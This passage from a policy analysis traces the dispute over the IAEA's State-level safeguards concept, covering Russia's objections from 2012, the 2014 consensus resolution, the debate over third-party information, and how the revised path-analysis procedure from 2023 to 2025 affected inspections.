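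Russia made its broadest attack two days later. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2014), Russia said that the Secretariat consulted nobody, read texts "in a manner favourable to itself" and kept producing plans and mechanisms of its own. Russia wanted the Board to control the Secretariat more strictly, and proposed that the supplementary document go to the Board "for consideration and decision". Cuba, Nicaragua and Costa Rica also wanted a decision, but by the General Conference, because the subject concerned every member.

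Australia replied that member states should not micromanage the Secretariat. Colombia called the proposal "not micromanagement but reassertion by Member States of their authority". Spain and the United Kingdom opposed any requirement for a decision, and Italy thought the document might satisfy everyone and make a decision unnecessary. The chairman concluded that the paragraph about applying State-level approaches to all states would have to be removed. Under the final resolution, as Mayhew quotes it, the Board would receive a document "for consideration and action". "Action" could mean either a decision or taking note again.

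The report was meant to calm the opposition but seems to have widened it. In December 2012 Hibbs thought that only Russia wanted the Board to decide, though he expected others to join it. Nine months later Saudi Arabia wanted the Board to do more than take note, and Cuba, Colombia, Venezuela and others wanted a decision by the full Conference.

### Whether the Board had to approve the concept

Russia argued that because the Board had approved the structure and content of comprehensive agreements, any change to their underlying concepts also needed the Board's approval. The United Kingdom answered that State-level approaches required no change to the legal basis of safeguards.

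The British answer is better as far as the agreements are concerned. The agreements set out what a state must report and where inspectors may go, and they cap routine inspection, but they do not prescribe how to plan inspections within those limits. Secretariat staff had also developed the Safeguards Criteria, which would themselves have needed approval if any new way of planning inspections amounted to a change in the agreements.

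The Secretariat's own past conduct gave Russia a stronger argument. In 2002 the Secretariat had taken its framework for integrated safeguards to the Board, and Russia told the committee that it supported State-level approaches in the sense agreed then. The later concept covered more states and changed more of the planning. It is odd that the Secretariat brought the smaller change to the Board for action but left the larger one to a few paragraphs of a yearly report. According to Hibbs, the Secretariat maintained that it alone made policy on how to implement safeguards, partly because the Board had taken note of the framework in 2002. But the Board had also asked the Director General to proceed, so the episode is poor evidence that the Secretariat can act without such a request. It also doesn't establish that the Secretariat is legally required to obtain one.

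States also disagreed in 2012 about how independent the Secretariat should be. The Philippines proposed a paragraph on maintaining "the independence of the Secretariat". Russia, supported by Belarus, objected that the Secretariat must act on the decisions of the agency's policy-making organs, and Singapore suggested "impartiality" instead (IAEA, *Record of the Third Meeting*, 2012). The Statute partly supports both sides. It puts the Board in control but also forbids the staff to take instructions from any single government, and the Philippines presumably had that rule in mind.

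A simple majority of the Board could still have ordered the Secretariat to stop, but in September 2013 the Board took note instead. The Board prefers consensus and seldom gives such orders. At the 2013 Conference, Saudi Arabia asked for an assurance that "strengthening" safeguards did not mean implementing the State-level concept. The chairman, an American, said that it did not, but added that this did not mean the Secretariat would stop implementing the concept. The Secretariat could therefore continue without majority support unless opposing governments assembled a majority against the concept.

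### Protocol powers by the back door

Some states suspected the Secretariat of using the concept as a "back door", in Mayhew's phrase, to apply the measures of the Additional Protocol in countries that had never accepted it. Russia told the 2012 Conference that the agency was asking states to accept measures outside both their safeguards agreements and their national law. Hibbs heard a more elaborate version, in which the agency was about to stop trying to persuade every state to sign the protocol and would extend its access without their consent.

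The suspicion was natural in countries without a protocol in force, which then included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria. In 2013 Saudi Arabia asked the committee's legal officer what purpose the protocol served if the agency already had the right to verify that declarations were complete. She answered that the protocol added tools but did not create the right, and Rockwood later gave the same answer in print.

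Amano replied directly in his report that in a state without a protocol, the agency would use only the measures in the comprehensive agreement. If the Secretariat kept to this, it gained no protocol powers in those states. Russia did not name any measure that went beyond an agreement, or any state that had received a request for one, so its charge lacks evidence.

A weaker form of the complaint is harder to dismiss, namely that a state may be legally free to refuse a voluntary visit and still expect the refusal to affect how the agency plans inspections there. Cooperation is one of the State-specific factors, and according to the same report it is important when the agency seeks clarification about possible undeclared activities. In 1995 the Secretariat itself had told the Board that voluntary cooperation was no lasting substitute for legal authority. Egypt came close to this point in 2013,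 when it said some members worried that they might acquire obligations through "Secretariat action not based on an unequivocal Board decision".

The defenders' favourable experience is a weak answer to this. Canada and Australia had protocols and the broader conclusion, and Russia correctly replied that they were in fact praising integrated safeguards. The drop in Canada's inspections is almost no guide to what the concept would mean in Argentina. Argentina's delegate had said in 2012 that her country had no problem with the substance of the paragraph on the concept, but she wanted to know whether the concept meant, in effect, integrated safeguards. A year later Amano reported that it went further, and Argentina's position hardened.

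### Equal treatment

Russian officials told Hibbs at a conference in Moscow in September 2012 that their problem with safeguards was discrimination, but they would not elaborate. He later heard of a specific grievance, that the agency had treated Iran far more harshly than South Korea although both had failed to report nuclear activities. South Korea had enriched uranium with a laser, and the agency made no finding of non-compliance.

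Hibbs found some Western experts who agreed with Russia in principle, though many of them added that South Korea's offence was slight compared with Iran's long record of deception. He rightly notes that the South Korean case had nothing to do with the State-level concept as such. The example is also weak because the Board, not the Secretariat, decides whether a country is in non-compliance. If South Korea escaped such a finding because it had powerful friends, the governments on the Board were responsible, and Russia wanted to put the Board in charge of the concept. The case also arose while inspectors in most countries were still following the uniform Safeguards Criteria, so uniform rules had not prevented it.

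The example does show that a country's alliances can affect how the agency as a whole responds to a violation. A government that already believed this had reason to worry about a system that allowed more judgement about individual states. In 2013 Russia proposed a paragraph saying that safeguards should remain non-discriminatory and only objective factors should determine how the agency applies them. Amano's report already listed non-discrimination among its principles, so nobody was disputing the principle.

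They differed over who could check that the Secretariat observed it. To ensure consistency between states, the report relied on written procedures, staff training and oversight within the safeguards department. These were sensible precautions, but the Secretariat would be supervising itself. Under the Safeguards Criteria, outsiders could compare two countries' inspections, and the report offered them no test as simple as that. Russia did not object to different treatment as such, since it had always supported integrated safeguards, under which some states get fewer inspections than others with similar plants.

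### Authority and consultation

Much of the argument in these two years failed to distinguish the complaint that the Secretariat lacked the authority to apply the State-level concept from the complaint that it had not explained what it was doing. If it lacked the authority, it had to stop until the Board or the states concerned granted it, but if it had the authority and had only failed to explain its work, it could continue and provide the explanation.

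Several defenders of the concept concede that the Secretariat failed to explain it adequately. Mayhew denies that the Secretariat made decisions in secret, but accepts that it had not told member states enough for them to understand the concept. He adds that the Board had not been consulted on the internal procedures that appeared in the implementation report for 2011. Rockwood speaks more guardedly of "a perceived lack of transparency" and agrees that states needed further clarification. Neither thinks that this made the concept unlawful.

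Many of the states that raised questions in 2012 seem to have had the milder complaint. Switzerland said it was up to the Secretariat to inform all members, through the Board, how it envisaged developing the system. Argentina wanted more information, and Brazil wanted a paper. The Conference's request for a report met these demands without deciding anything about authority. That was probably the only outcome that Russia and the United States could both agree on, but it left a great deal depending on the quality of the report.

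Consultation would have let governments object while the plan was still easy to change, and their objections would have carried some weight in later arguments about what states had accepted. The Secretariat's announcements went unchallenged for seven years, but they gave governments too little information to object in this way.

### Why Russia changed its position

It is not obvious why Russia led the opposition. It has no comprehensive agreement and, as Rockwood points out, had supported all the early efforts to strengthen safeguards. Hibbs was told that it had no objection to State-level approaches in Russia.

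Russia maintained from September 2012 that it had not changed its mind. It said it still supported integrated safeguards as the Board had agreed to them in 2002, but regarded the State-level concept as going further. That account is consistent with how the concept grew, but it doesn't explain why Russia waited seven years to object after the Secretariat first announced the wider version.

Mayhew suggests a possible reason for the objections that is unrelated to foreign policy. The implementation report that the Board received in June 2012 gave more operational detail than the previous year's, including on the State-specific factors and the state evaluation groups. A 2010 speech by the head of safeguards had unintentionally given the impression that the concept was a new practice, and the report may have strengthened that impression. Nobody had consulted the Board about the procedures. This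 explanation fits the date of the first objections better than any other.

Most of the people Hibbs questioned preferred a political explanation. They mentioned Libya and Syria, which the Board had found in breach of its agreement in June 2011. They also cited the agency's November 2011 report on Iran, because Russia was thought to fear that findings based on intelligence might be used to justify an American attack. These events are documented, but the evidence linking them to Russia's objections comes from interviews, apparently not with the Russians who made the decision. Hibbs's sources also brought up quarrels in two other international bodies and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had happened ten years earlier. Such a broad list could explain almost any Russian complaint at almost any time, so it does little to explain this one.

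President Vladimir Putin's instructions to his ambassadors are better documented. Grove, in *Putin says the West is on the decline* (2012), reported that on 9 July 2012 Putin condemned unilateral action in international disputes and told Russian diplomats to be on guard against a Western backlash. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, says that Putin urged the ambassadors to defend the national interest more vigorously, referring to Libya, Syria and Iran, and that Russia became more assertive about safeguards "at about this time". The speech may have encouraged Russian diplomats in September, but it cannot have caused the outburst that started the dispute, because that came at the Board's June meeting.

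Hibbs also reports that senior staff who had worked in American government agencies and laboratories had done much to guide the development of safeguards, and that Russian diplomats in Vienna knew it. This could be checked against the careers of those staff, but Hibbs names none of them. He infers how much it mattered in Moscow from a wider Russian resentment at having been brushed aside after the Cold War. If Russia believed that American experts were writing the inspectors' procedures, it had an obvious reason to want those procedures submitted to the Board for approval.

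A general turn against the West fits less well with Russia's conduct in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where exporting countries coordinate their controls. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Hibbs on The IAEA's State Level Approach to Safeguards* notes that Russia was more cooperative there at the time. The article also says that Russia may simply have wanted more detail.

The motive behind the objections does not refute them. Switzerland, which had no quarrel with Washington over Syria, also thought the Secretariat was moving too fast. The concept's defenders had interests too, since several of them could expect fewer inspections under it. Hibbs took the political explanation seriously, but in 2014 he still called Russia's questions at a safeguards symposium that October good. He said the agency had to answer them to governments' satisfaction if the concept was to develop further.

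Russia's motives matter more for predicting what would end the dispute. A clearer document might satisfy a government that did not understand the procedures, but it would do little to satisfy one whose real complaint was about American power. In December 2012, some people were telling Hibbs that the problem would vanish by mid-2013, but he doubted this and thought it might last into 2014.

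## Consultations, assurances and remaining objections, 2013 to 2014

The General Conference asked in September 2013 for a longer document on the State-level concept, and the Secretariat spent most of the following year asking governments what they wanted in it. Tero Varjoranta, who became head of the safeguards department that October, devoted much of his first year to these talks. Former officials and diplomats later told Mayhew that both sides had benefited.

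### A year of questions

On 8 November 2013 the Secretariat sent all member states a note in which it grouped the questions from the September meetings under eight headings, such as the legal framework, the State-specific factors and the use of information, and asked whether it had missed anything. The IAEA received 18 written replies, 17 from governments and one from the European Union. Russia, Iran, Brazil, Cuba, India, the United States and the United Kingdom were among those that replied. Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which had all raised doubts at the 2013 Conference, did not reply.

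Six technical meetings followed between 28 January and 2 July 2014. The Secretariat agreed to some governments' wish that they be open to everyone and organized by theme. It added two subjects that came up along the way, the protection of confidential information and the process for reaching the yearly conclusions. In February it postponed the document from June to September to allow more time. It also held 17 private meetings, partly to discuss what a State-level approach would mean for a particular country.

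About 90 to 100 representatives attended each open meeting from February on. Twenty-three delegations spoke in February, when the subject was the concept's scope and objectives, and 20 spoke in March about inspection effort and the State-specific factors. Only nine spoke in April, when the subject was information, but third-party information was still the first of Russia's objections that October. The small number of speakers in April was poor evidence that governments were satisfied, since they may have preferred to discuss intelligence in private.

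The last meeting dealt with the document's outline. The Secretariat then wrote the text and issued it in August, about a month before the Board met. Governments therefore probably influenced which questions the document covered more than how the Secretariat answered them.

### What the second report added

The new document, GOV/2014/41, explained the procedures at much greater length than the August 2013 report, and the Secretariat included a glossary at governments' request. It also contained several commitments that the first report had omitted or only implied.

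| Subject | August 2013 | August 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements covered | Comprehensive agreements only | All three types |
| Legal limits | The state's agreement and any protocol govern safeguards | The same, plus no new rights or obligations and no modified interpretation |
| Additional Protocol | Without one, the agency uses the measures in the agreement | The same, plus a statement that the concept is no substitute for a protocol |
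| State-specific factors | A list, with two brief examples | An explanation of each factor, with examples and legal references |
| Third-party information | A mention among other sources | A description of how staff check it and follow it up |
| Consultation | "Appropriate consultations" with the state | A list of the subjects and stages of consultation |

Some of the assurances were narrower than they sounded. The IAEA wrote that path analysis would focus on nuclear material and not on how a state might build a weapon, which Russia welcomed. But it added in a footnote that if credible signs of weapons work in a state with a comprehensive agreement came to its attention, it would follow them up and inform the Board. The Secretariat also wrote that it did not aim to shift inspection effort from one group of states to another. This described only its purpose, and the amount of inspection in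 any one country could still rise or fall within the limits of its agreement.

### The promise about interpretation

The most important addition was the statement that applying the concept would not introduce any additional rights or obligations for states or the agency, "nor any modification in the interpretation of existing rights and obligations". This sentence appears in the summary and, with small changes, in three later paragraphs.

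Whether the Secretariat has kept this promise depends on what the interpretation was in August 2014, and the parties disagreed about that. In the same document, the IAEA said that under a comprehensive agreement it seeks to verify that a state has declared all the nuclear material it should, and it cited 25 paragraphs of the model agreement on the duties involved. Joyner, the American law professor, read the model agreement as a set of procedures for checking declared material, with special inspections as the only way to go further. Brazil had accepted verification of completeness only for the initial inventories of two countries.

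A government that held either view could welcome the promise, because it would take the existing interpretation to be the narrow one, while the Secretariat could sincerely make the promise with the broad one in mind. Even the changes that followed the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme were still disputed. Rockwood complained in 2014 that some states were using the dispute over the State-level concept to question measures in place since the early 1990s.

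The Secretariat's promise that the concept changes no interpretation still limits what it can argue. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice counts as an interpretation only if it shows that the parties agree. The Secretariat could therefore hardly argue later that states had accepted a new interpretation by cooperating with State-level approaches.

The document also contains some more definite tests. It lists the means the IAEA will use to look for undeclared material in a state without a protocol, and a government could point to that list if inspectors demanded another kind of access.

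But the promise covers only safeguards under the concept as the two reports describe it, not new readings of an agreement that the Secretariat might adopt for other reasons. The Secretariat would also normally be the first to decide whether a change was a new interpretation or only a new way of implementing the old one, which was what the critics had been arguing about since 2012.

### The resolution of September 2014

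In September the Board responded to the document by taking note of it, as it had before. The General Conference, which a year earlier had compromised on a document for the Board's "consideration and action", met the following week. Austria introduced a draft safeguards resolution with one new paragraph on the concept. It told the committee that the Board had "taken up and acted upon" the document, according to the IAEA's record of the morning meeting on 24 September.

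Russia thought little progress had been made. That afternoon it asked for another report for "consideration and action" in 2015 and proposed a long series of new paragraphs, most of which repeated assurances from the Secretariat's document. Russia wanted these assurances in a resolution because the Board had only taken note of the document. Russia agreed with Rockwood that taking note, in the words of the IAEA's record, "implied neither approval nor disapproval".

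Supporters of the concept were reluctant to repeat the Secretariat's own assurances. The United Kingdom said that a list of them would be "both repetitive and controversial". Small omissions could change what the assurances meant. Russia proposed saying that checking states' nuclear accounts should remain the primary basis for drawing conclusions. The Secretariat had written that these checks were the primary basis for one conclusion, that a state had not diverted declared material. Russia's version would have implied that the accounts a state supplies are also the main evidence about material it has not declared. Canada restored the missing words, and a Secretariat director preferred Canada's version. Another Russian paragraph noted that the agency would focus for the time being on updating the existing State-level approaches, and asked for a progress report so that approaches for other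 states "could be properly developed". Spain objected that this did not accurately reflect the document, in which the Secretariat also said it would progressively develop approaches for the other states.

During the discussion, Russia welcomed that essentially nobody had objected to its principles. Finland replied that it had not yet commented on them and that its silence did not mean it agreed.

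To resolve the disagreement, Brazil suggested a paragraph stressing the importance of the assurances and listing the main ones. The IAEA's record of the Friday morning meeting shows that delegations had negotiated until midnight and still needed more time. The Conference then adopted resolution GC(58)/RES/14 by consensus. According to Mayhew, the resolution says that the concept "does not, and will not" create further rights or duties, and does not change how anyone interprets existing ones. This is very close to what Brazil had proposed.

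A consensus resolution is better evidence of what states accept than a document the Board has merely noted. The states agreed that the interpretation had not changed, but they did not say what it was. The present tense also suited both sides. The Secretariat's supporters could read "does not" as agreement that nothing done so far had altered anyone's obligations, while critics could treat it as a standard for judging past conduct as well as future plans.

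The resolution went furthest in paragraph 25, on the development and use of State-level approaches. The paragraph requires close consultation and coordination with the state, and the state's agreement on practical arrangements for all the measures that inspectors will use in the field, if such arrangements do not already exist. Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the Board, had feared that consultations would turn into briefings at which the Secretariat told a state what it was going to do. In a speech to a safeguards symposium in Vienna in October 2014, he quoted the paragraph and called it "a serious improvement" (Berdennikov 2014, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*).

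The Secretariat had already written that subsidiary arrangements, or separate procedures agreed with the state, "normally" covered such practical matters. The resolution made this practice a requirement. A government could hold out for acceptable terms before the agency installed a remote camera or began a new scheme of unannounced visits, but the resolution did not give states a veto over inspections, because the right to inspect comes from the safeguards agreement.

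The other new paragraphs that Berdennikov describes concern reporting. The Secretariat would keep the Board informed of progress and issue periodic updates, and the Director General would report to the 2015 Conference. Russia had wanted the next report to go to the Board for action but got only a commitment to regular information. For the immediate future, the Secretariat would concentrate on updating the approaches for the 53 states that already had them.

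Together the document and the resolution amounted to a political settlement. The Secretariat could continue developing State-level approaches without asking the Board to approve the concept, while the critics had a text, adopted by consensus, that they could use to judge the Secretariat's conduct. South Africa told the committee that the Secretariat's document would be "a point of reference should any inconsistency arise".

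After the settlement, the two sides still disagreed about who was in charge of implementing safeguards. The IAEA had explained that the Board's approval of a safeguards agreement authorizes the Director General to implement it. Berdennikov accepted this but denied that it made implementation the Secretariat's exclusive responsibility, arguing that nothing stops the policy-making organs from setting the "core parameters". He is right about the Board, which the Statute places above the Director General. But he overstated the General Conference's power when he described its resolutions as a tool for managing the safeguards system, because under the Statute the Conference can normally only make recommendations on safeguards.

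### What a state can see of its own plan

Paragraph 25 concerns work in the field, but much of a State-level approach is decided in Vienna. The IAEA says it consults a state about State-specific factors, especially those that may affect inspections, and about field trials of new measures. During the year, inspectors and national officials discuss plant schedules and any results that do not fit the state's declarations, such as an environmental sample with unexpected particles. Afterwards, the agency sends statements to the state on what it verified and concluded.

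The Secretariat keeps the approach itself and the annual implementation plan internal, and presumably decides which parts of an approach are relevant enough to discuss with the state. The state's right to consultation therefore does not include a right to see how the Secretariat ranked the paths the state might take to obtain material for a weapon.

Suppose the Secretariat gives a research reactor a higher priority and wants cameras there. The state would have to agree on where the cameras go and how they send their data. It might also learn which factor had prompted the request. But it could not check whether the priority was justified, or whether another country with the same kind of reactor had been given the same priority.

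Some of this secrecy is justified, because a government that knew which paths had low priority would know where inspectors were least likely to look. That justifies keeping the ranking from the state, but not from an independent reviewer. The IAEA mentions periodic audits of its safeguards processes by people from outside the department, but it does not say that the auditors reassess the ranking of paths for any particular state.

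### Third-party information

The longest part of Berdennikov's criticism concerned information the agency does not collect itself. He accepted that the Secretariat may use all the safeguards-relevant information it has, but said this was not a "blank check". Third-party information can come from governments, organizations or private individuals, and he saw no mechanism to guarantee that it is accurate and authentic. He warned that interested parties might spread false allegations to pressure a state. Intelligence services might also use inspectors to check their own reports, which he said would turn the safeguards department into a branch of those services.

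He argued that if the Secretariat used any information other than its own inspection results, it should reveal the origin and be ready to defend the information's credibility in an open discussion at the Board. It should accept third-party information only if the supplier provided it officially and openly. This went well beyond Russia's proposal to the General Conference a month earlier, which covered only states without a protocol, and only cases in which the Secretariat found that the state had not cooperated. The United States had said that even this narrower proposal seemed to exceed what the Board had discussed.

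The IAEA had already described its checks in the August document. Staff with the relevant expertise assess whether a source is credible and whether the technical content makes sense and matters for safeguards. If they have questions, the agency always approaches the state concerned first. The Secretariat acknowledged that some third-party information had lacked credibility, while other information had proved accurate. Some of it is fairly routine, such as the roughly 150 reports the agency receives each year of nuclear-related purchasing enquiries that suppliers turned down.

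Amano described the same practice in a 2019 speech in Washington, which Mayhew quotes: "We do not take any information at face value." He said that if the agency judges information to be broadly credible, it asks the state for clarification or seeks access, and otherwise it takes no action. His explanation is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from the head of the Secretariat and does not answer Berdennikov's complaint that the Secretariat alone decides what is credible.

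The agency's record on Iraq is stronger evidence. In the early 2000s the United States used falsified information to justify invading the country, and the IAEA quickly concluded that the information was "not authentic". The Secretariat was able and willing to contradict its most powerful member when doing so was very unwelcome. But one case cannot show how often it judges such information correctly, and a crude forgery is easier to reject than a report that is partly true or concerns a building that no longer exists.

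Mayhew adds that the agency can act on an allegation only if it concerns a particular place that inspectors can visit, and that allegations alone do not prove non-compliance. The Board, rather than the Secretariat, made the finding in the Syrian case of 2011, and it relied on American intelligence. That reliance is not evidence that the Secretariat's checks failed, but it makes Berdennikov's concern about the influence of one government's information harder to dismiss.

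His remedy would probably do more harm than the problem. Few intelligence services would give the agency anything if it had to name them and explain their sources to 35 governments. Before the Gulf War, governments that knew about Iraq's purchases gave the agency no usable evidence even without such a rule. A more modest reform would be to tell the accused state enough about the allegation for it to reply, while protecting the source. The Secretariat went some way towards this by committing to approach the state first, but it did not say how much of the evidence it would share. The August document therefore answered the objection that the checks had not been explained, but critics could still object that nobody outside the Secretariat could test them.

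### Inquiries without an end

In states without an Additional Protocol, the agency looks for signs of undeclared activities but never concludes that no such activities exist. Berdennikov feared that this could become an "endless quest", with the Secretariat increasing inspections under the pretext of checking one sign after another. He wanted a fixed procedure in which the Secretariat would first ask the state for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy the Secretariat, it would report its findings and its discussions with the state to the Board, which would decide what to do.

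The first step was already the Secretariat's practice, but the second is more difficult. Russia had told the General Conference that in such a case the Secretariat "could not intensify its safeguards efforts" and had to refer the matter to the Board. But the IAEA had written in 2013 that follow-up might include more safeguards activities within the limits of the agreement. The agency could also request a special inspection. Russia was therefore asking the Board to restrict how the Secretariat used its existing powers. The Board could do this, but it would be awkward to present the restriction as merely protecting the promise that existing rights would not change.

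The Secretariat offered these states some protection. It said that the concept was not a means of obtaining the information and access that only a protocol provides, and the general ceiling on routine inspections remained. But it did not set a point at which an inquiry had to end. A state could answer every question and still receive new ones the following year, with no finding that would clear it. This left Berdennikov's objection unanswered in this respect, although a state can itself bring the matter to the Board under its safeguards agreement.

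Joyner, whose blog published the new document, had a broader version of the same worry. In Arms Control Law's *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), he wrote that his view of the programme had changed little in a year. He expected the agency to pay less attention to "good states" and concentrate on a list of "suspect states", chosen by a process open to subjectivity and politics. It would assume that the listed states had bad intent and monitor every conceivable path to a weapon.

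Joyner is right that states with the broader conclusion get more relaxed treatment. But the Secretariat analyses the acquisition paths of every state with a comprehensive agreement, and it covers all the paths of every state for which it has not reached the broader conclusion, so neither step is a sign of suspicion. The most common reason for lacking the broader conclusion in 2014 was also less sinister than Joyner implied. Fifty-five states had no additional protocol, and another 54 had one but were still waiting for the agency to complete its evaluation.

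### How objective the factors are

The Secretariat called its list of six State-specific factors exhaustive and described each factor as objective. Berdennikov disputed both claims. He said that only the six headings were fixed and that the elements under each were just examples, so the Secretariat could reinterpret or change them without the Board's approval.

The IAEA's text supports Berdennikov. It lists six things that a state's fuel cycle and related technical capabilities "may include, for example", from the number of nuclear facilities to the ability to build an enrichment plant. Berdennikov thought this category so vague that almost anything could count as a related capability. A large chemical industry might count, for instance, because reprocessing spent fuel is largely a chemical process. Mayhew describes this factor as relatively uncontroversial, which is hard to reconcile with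 Berdennikov's speech.

A completely closed list would also have drawbacks, since the Secretariat would have to return to the Board whenever a new technology created a new way to make nuclear material. The Secretariat could meet most of the concern with little effort by telling the Board when it begins to use a new element. The periodic updates under the 2014 resolution would be a natural place to do this.

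The charge of subjectivity concerned two factors in particular, a state's cooperation with the agency and the agency's experience in the state. Berdennikov said that both depend on the Secretariat's judgement and opinion. Mayhew concedes that cooperation is hard to measure in the abstract but answers that one can easily check signs of it, such as when a state's report arrived, how long the state took to answer a question and whether it issued an inspector's visa.

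This answer works well for deadlines and visas, but less well for the quality of a reply. If two states each reply to an inquiry within 20 days, and the Secretariat considers one reply satisfactory and the other evasive, only the Secretariat's judgement separates the two cases. The factor on experience is similarly mixed. It includes matters of fact, such as whether a state ships samples late or lets plant operators attach the agency's electronic seals, but also whether an anomaly remains unresolved, which depends partly on what the Secretariat will accept as an explanation.

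According to Mayhew, some governments also worried that the factor on national accounting systems might discriminate against developing countries, which are less likely to have advanced systems. One state that was about to move to integrated safeguards feared that a poor assessment could also make it lose the broader conclusion. Mayhew replies that the factor exists to reduce inspections where a system is good, and that the agency helps states improve weak ones. He accepts that a weak system could in theory prevent the agency from reaching the broader conclusion in a particular year, if the agency lacked the resources to make up for the deficiency.

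The 2014 document made one real concession on cooperation. The IAEA wrote that the cooperation it considers is the kind specified in a state's safeguards agreement, and it listed duties of its own, such as reporting inspection results on time. It also said that if a state could not accommodate a measure such as remote monitoring, the agency would look for another. These statements largely address the complaint that a state might be penalized for refusing a voluntary measure. But the list of what counts as cooperation also includes how a state responds to questions, and the Secretariat may treat a government's refusal of a voluntary visit as its response.

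## State-level approaches in use and later disputes, 2015 to 2026

The 2014 settlement let the Secretariat keep writing State-level approaches, and at first it worked quickly. By 2016 it had updated the approaches for the 53 states under integrated safeguards. It then turned to other states, and at the end of 2019 it had approaches for 132 states, according to Bytchkov and Cooley. All but one of these states had comprehensive safeguards agreements.

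### Which states have an approach

The figures for June 2023 in this table come from Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website on nuclear disarmament.

| Type of state | Approaches in 2014 | End of 2019 | June 2023 | All states of this type, end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement, protocol and broader conclusion | 53 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, no broader conclusion | 0 | 37 | 37 | 62 |
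| Comprehensive agreement only | 0 | 27 | 26 | 44 |
| Voluntary offer agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Item-specific agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 53 | 132 | 135 | 183 |

The totals make the concept look more widespread than it is. In 2019 all 27 states in the third row also had small quantities protocols, so they had little or no nuclear material to inspect. Another ten states, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Syria, had a comprehensive agreement but neither an Additional Protocol nor a small quantities protocol, and none of them had a State-level approach. Several of them had worried in 2012 and 2013 that the concept would give inspectors the Additional Protocol's powers without the states' consent. That fear was still untested five years after the settlement, and the numbers had barely changed by 2023.

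### A more uniform method

In July 2018 the Secretariat sent the Board a report, GOV/2018/20, on its experience with the updated approaches. The report covered only states under integrated safeguards. In 2019 the Secretariat began a project to make path analysis and the resulting approaches more consistent across states.

Outside specialists had the same concern. Bytchkov and Cooley wrote that the results of path analysis depended on each evaluation group's judgement of what a state could do and how long it would need. They also mentioned doubts about how thoroughly the groups reviewed and documented their work. Safeguards officials Massimo Aparo and Therese Renis had acknowledged those doubts in a 2019 conference paper.

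The Secretariat finished the project in 2023 and adopted a revised internal procedure in 2024. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report to the General Conference, describes it in some detail. So far, the procedure applies only to states with the broader conclusion.

Under the revised procedure, an evaluation group starts from a model undeclared facility with standard times for processing one significant quantity of material, instead of estimating from scratch how long a secret plant would take to build and run. It also uses a standard account of the industry, equipment and knowledge that a state would need. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the Secretariat with this work. Russia, which had complained about secrecy in 2012, was among the 13, as was Brazil.

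The group then sorts the paths by how long the state would need to complete them: near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). Bytchkov and Cooley had described paths longer than five years as implausible. The revised procedure gives these paths their own category, though the report does not specify how much effort they receive.

The "path coverage goals" come next and define how likely the agency should be to detect a state following each path. The goals are higher for paths that are short or that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or the misuse of an enrichment or reprocessing plant. To meet these goals, the Secretariat sets a performance target for each step on a path.

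The report contains no formula for this, but a simple example shows the choice involved. Suppose a path has two steps and the goal is a 50 percent chance of detection. If the chances at each step are independent, the agency can reach the goal with a 50 percent chance at the first step and no effort at the second, or with about 30 percent at each, since 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.51. The Secretariat says it considers cost and the availability of effective measures, so where it can detect one step at low cost, it will probably put most of its effort there. Inspectors might then spend more time in a state with a declared plant on the path than in one whose path runs mostly through hypothetical secret sites.

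The evaluation group still chooses the measures and how often to use them. It can cover several objectives in a single visit. Several levels of management and a committee review the plan before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

The procedure improves equal treatment. Two states with the same technical capabilities, agreements and conclusions should now start from the same goals. Bytchkov and Cooley had asked for standard methods and performance targets of roughly this kind. The procedure also shifts some discretion from evaluation groups to the department as a whole, because changing one departmental goal can alter the plans for dozens of states at once.

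Outsiders can read about the categories but not the numbers attached to them. By the Secretariat's own assessment, the procedure has given "consistent, well documented, and reproducible results". Bytchkov and Cooley noted in 2020 that nobody had independently assessed how effective or efficient the approaches were. The 2025 account of the new procedure describes only internal reviews.

The legal argument for the procedure rests on paragraph 6(c) of INFCIRC/153, which calls for concentrating on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material from which weapons "could readily be made". This is a good basis for giving separated plutonium more attention than natural uranium. It is a weaker basis for ranking states' paths by how fast they could build plants they do not have, although "readily" suggests that time matters.

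The Secretariat explained the procedure and asked for views on it in informal consultations with 25 members of the Board and other interested governments, but did not ask the Board to approve it. It also told the Conference that the procedure did not change how anyone's rights or obligations were interpreted, repeating the assurance of 2014. That seems right, since the procedure does not require states to report or open anything new. But the Secretariat again classified its own change as technical, and governments could comment on the method only as far as the Secretariat had explained it.

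### Fewer visits, or the same number

By June 2025 the Secretariat had applied the revised procedure to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected average annual number of inspections and other field activities stayed the same or fell. In a few it rose slightly because the existing plan did not meet the new performance targets. The focus also shifted within states, from some plants or materials to others.

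These figures are the best public evidence of how State-level planning affects inspections, and they point to both wider discretion for the Secretariat and lighter inspection. The Secretariat can move its effort around a country more freely than it could under a fixed list of checks. This has not led to more inspection in most of the countries concerned, and the figures do not support the fear of a large increase.

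These figures compare each state's plan with the one just before it, and most of those earlier plans were already State-level approaches, so the figures do not measure the change from the Safeguards Criteria. They count activities, and a short visit and a long inventory check may each count as one, so the number of inspection days could have changed differently. They also count what the Secretariat expects to do in an average year, which may differ from what it did.

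Budget limits may explain part of the result. The IAEA notes that the small overall effect was consistent with the need to keep within the department's existing resources. If the budget fixes the total effort, the department can direct more to one state only by reducing it elsewhere, so a finding of "no change" overall is little evidence of whether more effort was technically justified.

No such comparison exists for states without the broader conclusion, because the Secretariat was still adapting the procedure for them in August 2025. It planned to consider states with voluntary offer and item-specific agreements afterwards. The favourable figures therefore come only from states that had accepted an Additional Protocol and received the broader conclusion, which makes them a poor guide to what would happen in Egypt or Brazil.

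The plans are also confidential, so neither critics nor defenders can check whether the few increases fell on states with unpopular governments.

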